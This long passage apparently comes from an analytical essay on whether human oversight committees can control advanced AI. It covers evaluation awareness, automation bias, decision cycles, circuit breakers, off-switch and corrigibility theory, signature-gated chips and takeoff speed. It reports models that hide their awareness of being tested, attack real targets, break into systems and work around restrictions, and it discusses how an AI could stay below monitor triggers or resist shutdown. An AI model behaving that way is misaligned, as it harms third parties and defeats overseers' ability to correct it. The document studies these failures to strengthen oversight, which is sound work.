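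Real systems may be less strategic than the one in the example. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If the untrustworthy system in the example changed its conduct 43% of the time, a pass would raise the probability of trustworthiness to 67%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

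Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. If newer models respond the same way, their test results make them look safer than they are. Newer Claude models behave better in tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

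Asking the system whether it has noticed a test may not help much. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests (72%) and disclosed its awareness more often (11%). To find undisclosed awareness, overseers need methods that look inside the model, and outside evaluators need enough access to use those methods.

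Overseers could also make the opposite mistake and excuse bad conduct because the system thought the situation was simulated. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model's reasoning about simulation.

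A committee would probably see only a test report summarizing all of this. If the report makes the system look safer than it is, it misleads all fifteen members. Dietrich and List's theorem on shared evidence implies that adding members would not help.

### Whether the judgment remains their own

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who have responsibility but no power to prevent harm provide only an illusion of control. Overseers who have that power can still lose the understanding they need to use it, for example by relying on AI for help.

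Mitchell and colleagues review research on how this happens. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A committee that begins each meeting with an AI's briefing and recommendation would be prone to both problems.

Overseers also lose skill as they rely on automation. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more an automated system does, the less practice and awareness its human operators have when they suddenly need to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of AI users that found weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and a loss of professional skill. Experts also rely too heavily on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses it to work in an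 unfamiliar language. The committee could have the same problem, because most of its business would be outside most members' fields.

Much of this evidence concerns professionals who use AI tools throughout the day. Overseers who vote once a week and have their own staff might tire less. Loss of skill could be a greater problem for them, because once AI systems do nearly all the research, hardly anyone will still practise the work the committee has to judge.

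An AI can also influence people without trying to persuade them. Sycophantic models, which tend to agree with their users, validate people more often than human evaluators do in the same situations. Mitchell and colleagues report that users prefer these models and trust them more than less sycophantic ones. In another study they cite, some people's beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality over their conversations with Claude, and these people rated the conversations favourably. Overseers' satisfaction with an adviser would therefore be poor evidence that its advice was good. These findings concern ordinary conversations, so we can infer little from them about how well a system could sway a particular vote if it tried. The super-persuader that Bostrom and colleagues imagine would be a much harder case for overseers.

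Overseers' poor judgment could affect later systems, because developers train models partly on human feedback. If overseers keep approving mistakes that look correct, the next model may learn to make its mistakes harder to spot.

Some precautions look easy to adopt. Each overseer could write down a provisional judgment before reading the AI's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, keeping up their professional skills, and building in pauses at important points so that people think rather than approve by habit. The pauses would be easiest to fit in during a slow takeoff.

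### A committee that stops objecting

A President might make every decision himself but base each one on briefings by Agent-4. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests calling this an "epistemic handoff" and thinks it starts to look like a decision handoff in disguise. The President can still choose, but the AI has selected the facts and usually the options.

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* gradually loses control of decisions. In February 2028, Safer-3 sets out three strategies for dealing with China, and the President chooses one after consulting the committee. By April, the researchers are relying on a safety case and tests that AIs mostly wrote. At a summit in June, human delegates go through the formalities while AIs steer the negotiations on both sides. By July, Safer-4, the story's first superintelligence, has negotiated a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart,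 and the committee raises no objection.

The committee has made a decision handoff to Safer-4 without any rebellion by the system. Nobody has overruled the committee, the Spec still requires Safer-4 to obey it, and nothing in the story suggests that the system would refuse. *Types of Handoff to AIs* attributes the members' silence to past experience. Whenever they objected, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, they came to agree, and the objection achieved only a delay.

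Overseers could reach this point by learning sensibly from experience. Suppose 1% of a system's proposals are harmful and, as in the earlier voting example, each overseer objects to 70% of harmful proposals and 20% of good ones. About 97% of an overseer's objections will then be mistaken. A reasonable person who kept being wrong would object less often, and so would miss more of the harmful proposals the committee exists to stop.

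A long run of good advice is also weak evidence that a system can be trusted, because a misaligned system could give good advice while it waits for an opportunity to act against its overseers. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leaders have several apparent reasons to trust their system, DeepCent-2. It has been useful, has produced much convincing evidence of its trustworthiness, and has passed tests that older models built and ran. But it is misaligned, and it lies to them about its deal with the American system, Safer-4, while the Americans receive an accurate account. The Americans' main advantage comes from work they did months earlier, when they could still read their systems' reasoning. By July, neither government could easily tell from its AI's advice alone whether its trust was justified.

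Staff could keep overseers alert by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with the real ones and revealing the planted ones before anyone acted. If a tenth of all proposals were planted, about 30% of an overseer's objections would be correct instead of 3%, and the committee could measure how well it spots flaws. But humans or trusted AIs would have to invent the flaws, which might be much easier to spot than one that a superintelligence had hidden.

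Handing decisions over to AIs isn't always a mistake. *Types of Handoff to AIs* predicts that powerful people will trust AI systems too early but hand over decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop who mostly slows things down. A commenter replies that a full decision handoff would probably go well only if the AIs were wise and competent at tasks that are extremely hard to check, were really trying to do them well, and were not seeking power. The commenter thinks the first two conditions may be harder to meet than the third. Those two are also hard for overseers to confirm, because overseers are least able to tell good work from bad on these tasks.

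### Governing people who know more

Rost argues that theories of government depend on "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those who are governed. John Rawls wanted citizens to be able to follow the reasons for the use of political power. Philip Pettit wanted them to be able to contest it effectively, which requires them to recognise when someone is using it arbitrarily. Joseph Raz asked less of citizens. He thought they could accept an authority whose reasoning they don't understand if following it helps them act on reasons they already have, but they must still be able to judge its record.

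Rost sets six tests for an AI that holds a limited public office: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correcting it, freedom from domination, limits on its remit, and resilience under stress. An AI radically more capable than the people it serves fails four of them for structural reasons. Rost thinks better institutions could deal with two of these failures, those on remit and resilience. The other two would need new political theory to explain how to justify decisions to people who cannot follow the reasons, and how to free people from domination by an agent that will always be more capable than they are. The second problem arises because, on Pettit's account, an unchecked power to interfere is domination even if its holder is benevolent.

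The overseers delegate work to the committee's AI and must monitor the results, as people do with public officials. Rost worries that the relationship could be reversed, with the AI understanding the overseers far better than they understand it.

However, people already govern others who know far more than they do. Patients cannot judge a surgeon's technique, but they can find out how many of the surgeon's patients recover. Civilian ministers give orders to generals, and jurors decide between expert witnesses whose work they could not do themselves. Cognitive comparability is therefore too strong as a general rule about government if it means that the person in charge must be able to follow the expert's reasoning.

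These arrangements also depend on conditions that a superintelligence might remove. A surgeon's results appear within months, and surgeons don't perform well as a way to seize control of the hospital. Expert witnesses face rivals who are about as able as they are and have reasons to expose their mistakes. A minister who distrusts a general can ask another general. The overseers could use the same methods on a superintelligence where results come quickly and are hard to fake, such as whether a new battery holds its charge. Rost's argument is persuasive for the gravest decisions, such as whether to rewrite the system's goals or let it train its successor. The overseers would have much more trouble judging these proposals, because a mistake might become visible only after they had lost the power to correct it.

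Rost also draws on the philosopher David Estlund's point that superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. This supports keeping the final vote with humans even if the AI would decide better, but they would still need enough understanding to use that vote well.

The most promising reply to Rost is that overseers could have their own AI experts. The capability gap takes account of the overseers' tools, so a good adviser narrows it. A less capable system can notice that something is wrong with a more capable one without being able to do the same work. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-3, a weaker model, notices Agent-4's suspicious response to added noise.

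The adviser has to be independent as well as capable. In the same story, the older models that tested DeepCent-2 ran in data centres where DeepCent-2 may already have been in charge of security, so American diplomats suspected that it had sabotaged the tests. Trusted advisers would need separate computers and security staff, and they would have to be unwilling to collude with the system they were checking. *Types of Handoff to AIs* treats even a network of different companies' AIs watching one another as a form of trust handoff, because humans would be defenceless if all of them conspired. Still, a conspiracy among several differently trained systems seems less likely than a single system being misaligned, so overseers would take a smaller risk by relying on the network than on one system.

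Advisers also go out of date as other systems improve. Under the Elo formula, an adviser succeeds half the time when its skill at checking matches the other system's skill at evading checks, but only one time in eleven when the other system is 400 points ahead. The overseers would then need a more capable adviser and would have to decide whether to trust it, adding another link to the chain. They would have to do this more often if AI improved faster.

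## From a vote to a change in what the AI does

Even if the fifteen overseers have good advisers, correctly judge that a system is dangerous, and find ten votes to stop it, the system keeps running until staff turn the vote into instructions and carry them out. Somebody then has to check that it has really stopped. The vote is usually a small part of the decision cycle, which is the time from the first sign of a problem to a confirmed change in what the AI is doing.

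| Step | What sets its length | What the overseers can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices a sign | How much of the AI's activity people or monitors watch, and how soon | Continuous monitoring, and records the AI cannot edit |
| Staff work out what it means | Their access to the system, and how many innocent explanations fit | Investigators on call, with tests ready to run |
| The warning reaches the overseers | Layers of management, and fear of blame | A direct emergency channel |
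| The overseers meet | Calendars and time zones | Deputies and remote voting |
| They vote | The strength of the evidence, and the default | Standing orders that fix the response to each kind of evidence |
| Staff carry out the order | Who holds the switches, and whether they agree | Practised shutdown procedures |
| Someone confirms that it worked | How many copies of the AI exist, and where | Inspectors with their own instruments |

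Speeding up one step of the cycle helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. If a committee meets weekly, a newly noticed problem waits three and a half days on average for the next meeting. If the problem had already gone unnoticed for three months, holding an emergency meeting within the hour would shorten the cycle by only about 4%.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests shortening the reporting step by copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to top officials, including the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. As of 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, and the National Security Agency sent it to all recipients at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. An AI project could give its engineers a similar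 line to all fifteen overseers.

Carrying out and confirming an order can also go badly wrong. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. While trying to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

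Confirming a shutdown would be harder for an AI that can run as many copies, because inspectors would have to show that no copy was still running anywhere. They would need measurements that don't pass through the AI, such as a data centre's power use and network traffic.

### How long real cycles have taken

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, staff had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. A configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet.

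Stopping the tests took less than a day, but noticing the problem took at least twelve weeks, since the earliest of these incidents was in April. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic had the records all along but searched them only because another company had disclosed a similar problem.

The search also missed a set of test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, which staff found only in August while gathering records for an outside review. The noticing step therefore took about seven months.

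Smaller incidents can go unnoticed for months too. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam in the website's records and nobody had forwarded it to the police.

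Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers other incidents of this kind, some on US government websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

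A harmless act is easier to overlook than a serious one, so the 81 days may overstate how long a dangerous act would take to notice. But as far as anyone has reported, Claude was not trying to hide these actions from investigators. A misaligned system that expected an investigation would try to leave signs that looked just as trivial.

The US government moved much faster in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive warned the Treasury Secretary that users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The government imposed export controls the next night, Friday 12 June. Anthropic, which had dismissed Amazon's report, switched both models off within hours.

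The order took effect quickly but was poorly targeted. Fortune (2026) reported that night that it barred Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and the company's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to separate foreign users from others in real time, according to the Miami Herald, so it shut the models off for all its customers. The models returned on 1 July, nineteen days later. An overseer who wants to act quickly therefore needs precise controls in place beforehand, such as a way to withdraw one of the AI's powers or one group's access without shutting everything off.

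A company can also act before anyone outside depends on a model, for example by releasing it only if it does well in safety tests. If the model fails, the company only has to withhold it, and no customer loses a service. But the company would be judging its own product by its own standards. Its staff could also still run the model internally, where a dangerous system could already do harm.

Anthropic's shutdowns in June and July suggest that a determined organisation can stop a present-day AI system within about a day of recognising a reason to. However, none of the systems is known to have resisted, and in the incidents that Anthropic found in its records, it took much longer than a day for anyone to recognise the problem.

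### Rules that act before anyone votes

Stock exchanges have long used automatic rules to stop trading faster than a committee could. American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, except late in the day, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, and no meeting was needed to trigger them.

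Even a very short pause can help. On 6 May 2010, share indexes that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breakers then in force. But an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed, according to US regulators' *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Much of the trading that day was between computers, for which five seconds is a long time. AI systems may also work at many times human speed.

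Badly chosen triggers can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a stock-market circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. People who rely on an AI might also rush to finish risky work if they saw a halt coming.

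Anthropic now uses something like a circuit breaker in its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into types) that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. People investigate after the halt, so the AI doesn't keep acting while they work out what happened.

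The size of the automatic response should depend on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose a system takes ten million actions a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in a million. If each false alarm ends one task, staff have ten interrupted tasks to review each day. If each one shuts down the whole system, it will shut down ten times a day, and staff will soon switch the classifier off.

The stock-market comparison is also limited because nobody has a measure of misalignment comparable to a share index. The index is public, so everyone can see when it has fallen 7%. An automatic halt can respond to conduct that someone has specified beforehand, such as copying files to an outside server, but it would miss a flawed research plan that broke no rule. A superintelligence that knew the triggers could also stay just below them.

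Standing orders can cover some of the cases that need human judgment. For example, the overseers might decide in advance that if two independent teams find evidence of sabotage, the duty officer must cut the system's network access and call a meeting within six hours. A continue rule, under which the system stops unless the overseers vote to keep it running, covers cases where they can't meet. Neither measure helps if nobody has noticed the sabotage.

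All of this takes time to set up. The European Union first proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024, but the obligations for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. In an emergency, a committee would therefore have to rely on powers it had been given years earlier. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's intermittent checks do not equip regulators to oversee AI agents or intervene in their actions. They add that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay intervention.

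### The oversight gap

Noticing could take even longer as AI does more of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing an AI's output for errors.

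The need for oversight grows because automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions in a week than people do. If progress also speeds up, each decision matters more, since approving the next model could mean a much larger jump in capability than it does today. Meanwhile, the capacity for oversight may shrink, as companies may employ fewer researchers and those who remain may get out of practice. The results may also become harder to understand, for example if they use unfamiliar mathematics.

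Even a small shortfall in review capacity can add a long delay. Suppose a laboratory's staff can review 5,000 pieces of AI work a week and its agents produce 6,000. If the reviewers take everything in order, the backlog grows by 1,000 a week. After ten weeks a new piece of work waits two weeks for review. After a year it waits more than ten, which lengthens the laboratory's decision cycle by the same amount even though the reviewers have not slowed down. They could keep up by skipping a sixth of the work, but then they would never see some of the errors.

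Chan and colleagues also describe changes that could narrow the gap. Automating routine tasks could leave researchers more time for oversight, although a company might use that time to build more capable AI. More capable systems might make fewer mistakes. AI agents leave extensive logs, and developers can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept. AI tools could do much of the reviewing.

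Anthropic's search for more break-ins shows why that last possibility matters. After finding the January incident, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity, so the tools seem useful. But Claude was checking Claude's conduct, and if the reviewing model were misaligned in the same way as the model under review, the company might have learned very little.

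As Chan and colleagues point out, having the capacity for oversight also doesn't mean that anyone uses it. Anthropic, for example, could have read the April transcripts in April. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often its errors escape human review. A committee could treat a rise in the rate of escaped errors as a reason to slow the research until the reviewers catch up.

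### Whether the AI accepts the order

So far we have assumed that the AI stops when told to. But a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. This is true even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its overseers.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when an AI would want to leave its off switch alone. In their model, an AI is considering an action but doesn't know how good the action would be for a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Call the action's value to the human *U*, and count being switched off as zero. A human who knows *U* and chooses sensibly will allow the action if *U* is positive and press the switch if it is negative. The expected values are then:

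- *E*[*U*] if the AI acts at once
- 0 if it switches itself off
- *E*[max(*U*, 0)] if it waits for the human

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the AI thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6 because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The AI leaves the switch alone because the human's decision gives it useful information.

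This result depends on the AI being uncertain about what humans want and trying to give it to them. An AI that was certain the action was good would expect to gain nothing by waiting. A misaligned AI might know that the humans would object and have no reason to care.

Human error weakens the incentive further. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in the example above, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the AI does better by acting at once if *e* is above 40%. More generally, if the action would do either some amount of good or the same amount of harm, and the AI thinks good is more likely, it does better by waiting only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. An AI that was 95% sure would wait only for a human who erred less than 5% of the time. The overseers in the earlier voting example miss a danger 30% of the time, which is far above that limit.

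The argument is therefore least reassuring about a superintelligence, which might come to know the overseers' wishes better than they do and treat their votes as noise. Overriding them might turn out well if the AI were aligned and well informed, but the overseers couldn't confirm that beforehand. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey adds that mistakes in how developers set up the AI's beliefs or goals, the kind an off switch is meant to correct, could also lead it to ignore a shutdown command.

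Developers might try to build in corrigibility more directly, by setting the rewards so that the AI is exactly indifferent to whether somebody presses its shutdown button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues consider this approach in *Corrigibility* (2015). If an AI expects to achieve less when the button is pressed, it has a reason to prevent that, and if it expects to achieve more, it has a reason to get the button pressed. But an indifferent AI also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into its successors, which would be a serious gap in a system that helps to design the next generation.

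Today's models behave less consistently than the agents in these theories. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune). In the earlier break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but carried on. A newer test model stopped on its own when it realised its target was real. Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. Commitment to an assigned task was enough to make a model cross a limit. The newer model's conduct is encouraging, but Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from so few incidents.

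### Whether the staff carry it out

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors, or two-thirds, supported the decision. The board had the legal right to dismiss him and acted within a single day.

By Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for jobs Microsoft had offered them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on Tuesday, the company announced an agreement for Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

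The case concerned a person's job rather than an AI system, so it can't show how staff would respond to evidence of danger. The directors had given employees very little explanation, and many employees had money at stake because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. But the board clearly had only formal control. Its members could outvote Altman, but they couldn't run the company without the people who supported him.

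In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but complied within hours, because the government could enforce export law against it. A committee therefore needs that kind of legal backing or the trust of the people who operate the data centres, and preferably both, for its orders to be followed. To build that trust, it could agree with staff beforehand on what evidence would justify a halt, and promise to show them that evidence when it ordered one.

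Automation could make staff resistance less of a problem, since fewer people would be needed to carry out a vote. But this would also weaken a safeguard, because if ten overseers voted to seize power for themselves, an engineer who refused to help might be the last obstacle.

### Chips that need permission to run

A committee could use machines that turn themselves off, rather than rely on staff to do it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version of this in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). Large-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would work for all the hardware or none of it, so the signatories couldn't keep their own machines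 running while shutting down everyone else's.

The signatures are cryptographic. Each signatory uses a secret key to produce a code that the chip can check but nobody else can feasibly forge. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, *n* parties hold keys and the chip needs valid signatures from any *k* of them. Buterin's proposal is 3-of-3, so one refusal stops all the chips. A 10-of-15 scheme would enforce the fifteen overseers' continue rule in hardware, since any six could halt the AI by declining to sign, without having to persuade an engineer to act or the AI to cooperate.

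The choice of *k* and *n* also affects accidental halts. Suppose each signatory has a 2% chance of failing to sign in any week because of illness, a lost key or a cyberattack, independently of the others. A 3-of-3 scheme would fail in about 6% of weeks, or three times a year. A 10-of-15 scheme would fail only if at least six signatories failed in the same week, which would happen less than once in 50,000 years. That figure is too optimistic, because a single attack on software they all used could disable many of them together.

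Weekly signatures are a poor way to stop the AI in an emergency. If a danger appears at a random moment, the current permission has three and a half days left on average. Hourly signatures would shorten the wait, but no committee can deliberate every hour, so the members would probably let software sign for them. An automatic signature would be weak evidence that anyone still thought the system was safe.

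Buterin intended the scheme for a slower use, letting governments cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time so that humanity had longer to prepare. It would work only if the chips were already in most of the world's large data centres, which would need international monitoring. It also leaves open how to control a superintelligence that found a flaw in the chips, stole the keys or persuaded their holders to sign. But to keep running, an AI that couldn't forge the signatures would have to do one of these things before its current permission ran out, which is harder than ignoring an instruction to stop.

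### What a halt costs

A working off switch is little use if pressing it would do too much harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but some airlines and hospitals took days to recover, partly because staff had to repair many machines by hand. If a superintelligence ran power grids, hospitals and supply chains, stopping it suddenly could kill people, and the overseers would know that when they voted.

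This changes how much evidence they would want. In the simplest case, a halt is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, *H* is the harm that a halt would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the halt. If the harm is 100 times the cost, a 1% chance of danger justifies stopping. If growing dependence makes a halt thirty times as costly and the harm stays the same, it takes a 30% chance. The early warnings that would once have been enough no longer are, even though nobody has changed the voting rule.

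For a danger as serious as human extinction, *H* might be large enough to justify a halt even at a very low probability. But a halt immediately hurts people who can complain, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and may never become visible. An elected official on the committee could be right to stop the system and still lose the next election because of it.

AI companies already prefer partial measures. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some releases, offered some models to selected partners first and paused some training, but that neither company is stopping. Partial measures can be sensible because they keep the burden of caution small enough for a company to bear. They are less suitable for a system that might be dangerous as a whole, because whatever keeps running could help it avoid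 correction.

Overseers can also keep *C* down by limiting what depends on the system. They could require hospitals and power companies to practise working without it, and keep an older, better-understood AI ready to take over essential tasks. In June, customers who lost access to Fable and Mythos could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. Last year's system may be able to do most of this year's work if AI improves slowly, but an older system will soon be unable to handle the essential tasks if each generation overtakes the last within weeks.

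## How fast capability could grow

A new generation of AI could overtake the last within weeks or years, depending largely on how much AI speeds up its own development. AI that is better at research produces the next improvement sooner, and this feedback drives I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three such feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or helps produce more chips. The software loop needs no new factories, so most arguments for a fast takeoff rely on it.

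The AI research multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 10, a laboratory makes ten months' progress in one month. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that most people he meets at the leading laboratories now code entirely through AI systems. The multiplier could still be small. If coding took up half of researchers' time and became 20 times faster, research as a whole would go only 1.9 times faster, because the other half would take as long as before.

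Nobody knows the present multiplier very precisely. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project collected several estimates of how much AI speeds up coding alone. A study by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times, though they may well overstate how much their own product helps. For AI research labour as a whole, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times.

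AI systems still need human help to build better AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one AI carrying out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague instruction. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

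### A simple model of the loop

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of computers. Let *E* be cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that has gone into the software so far. The simplest model of the loop is

*S* = *E*^*r*

d*E*/d*t* = *c* × *S*

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *r* is the return to research. If total effort doubles, software doubles at *r* = 1, improves 2.3 times at *r* = 1.2, and improves only 1.4 times at *r* = 0.5. The equation for d*E*/d*t* makes effort pile up in proportion to *S*, because better software does more research each month.

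Ideas also get harder to find. To double *S*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so each one takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

At *r* = 1.2, for example, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much effort as the last one, but the AI works twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 11% less time. Doublings get shorter whenever *r* is above 1, all take the same time when *r* is exactly 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, and get longer when *r* is below 1.

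| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 2.5 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. Raising *r* from 1 to 1.2 shortens the time this takes by less than four months, so the loop can accelerate without being explosive. In theory, there would be infinitely many doublings within about nine months at *r* = 1.2, but real software would reach some limit first because no program can get unlimited work out of limited hardware.

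The starting speed matters as much as *r*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, which is a doubling roughly every eight months. If full automation made research eight times faster, the first doubling would take a month, as in the table. At *r* = 1.2, ten doublings would take about two years if automation made research only twice as fast, and less than two months if it made research 32 times as fast.

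In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use this kind of model to forecast how fast AI would improve if it fully automated AI research while computing power stayed fixed. They guess that such AI would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, and that *r* would be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2 on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that there is about a 60% chance that the loop would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

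This intermediate view is useful, but the table shows that it depends heavily on the guess about *r*. The loop stops after a few doublings if *r* is at the bottom of the range, but runs its course within a few months if *r* is at the top.

### The brake from computing power

The model above has AI researchers making progress by thought alone. Real ones would also have to train models to find out whether their ideas worked, and that takes chips. Economists often describe such a mixture of inputs with a formula that gives the pace of research as

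(½ × *L*^*ρ* + ½ × *K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *L* is research labour and *K* is computing power for experiments, both set at 1 today. The halves give the two equal weight. The number *ρ* describes how easily one can replace the other. When *ρ* is negative, each is a bottleneck for the other.

With *ρ* at −0.2 and computing power fixed, a hundred times as much labour makes research only six times faster. A million times as much makes it about 24 times faster, and an unlimited supply makes it at most 32 times faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar limit of 30 for adding unlimited "God-like AIs" to the work.

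But the ceiling depends heavily on *ρ*. It is 4 when *ρ* is −0.5 and about 1,000 when *ρ* is −0.1. Forethought quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research.

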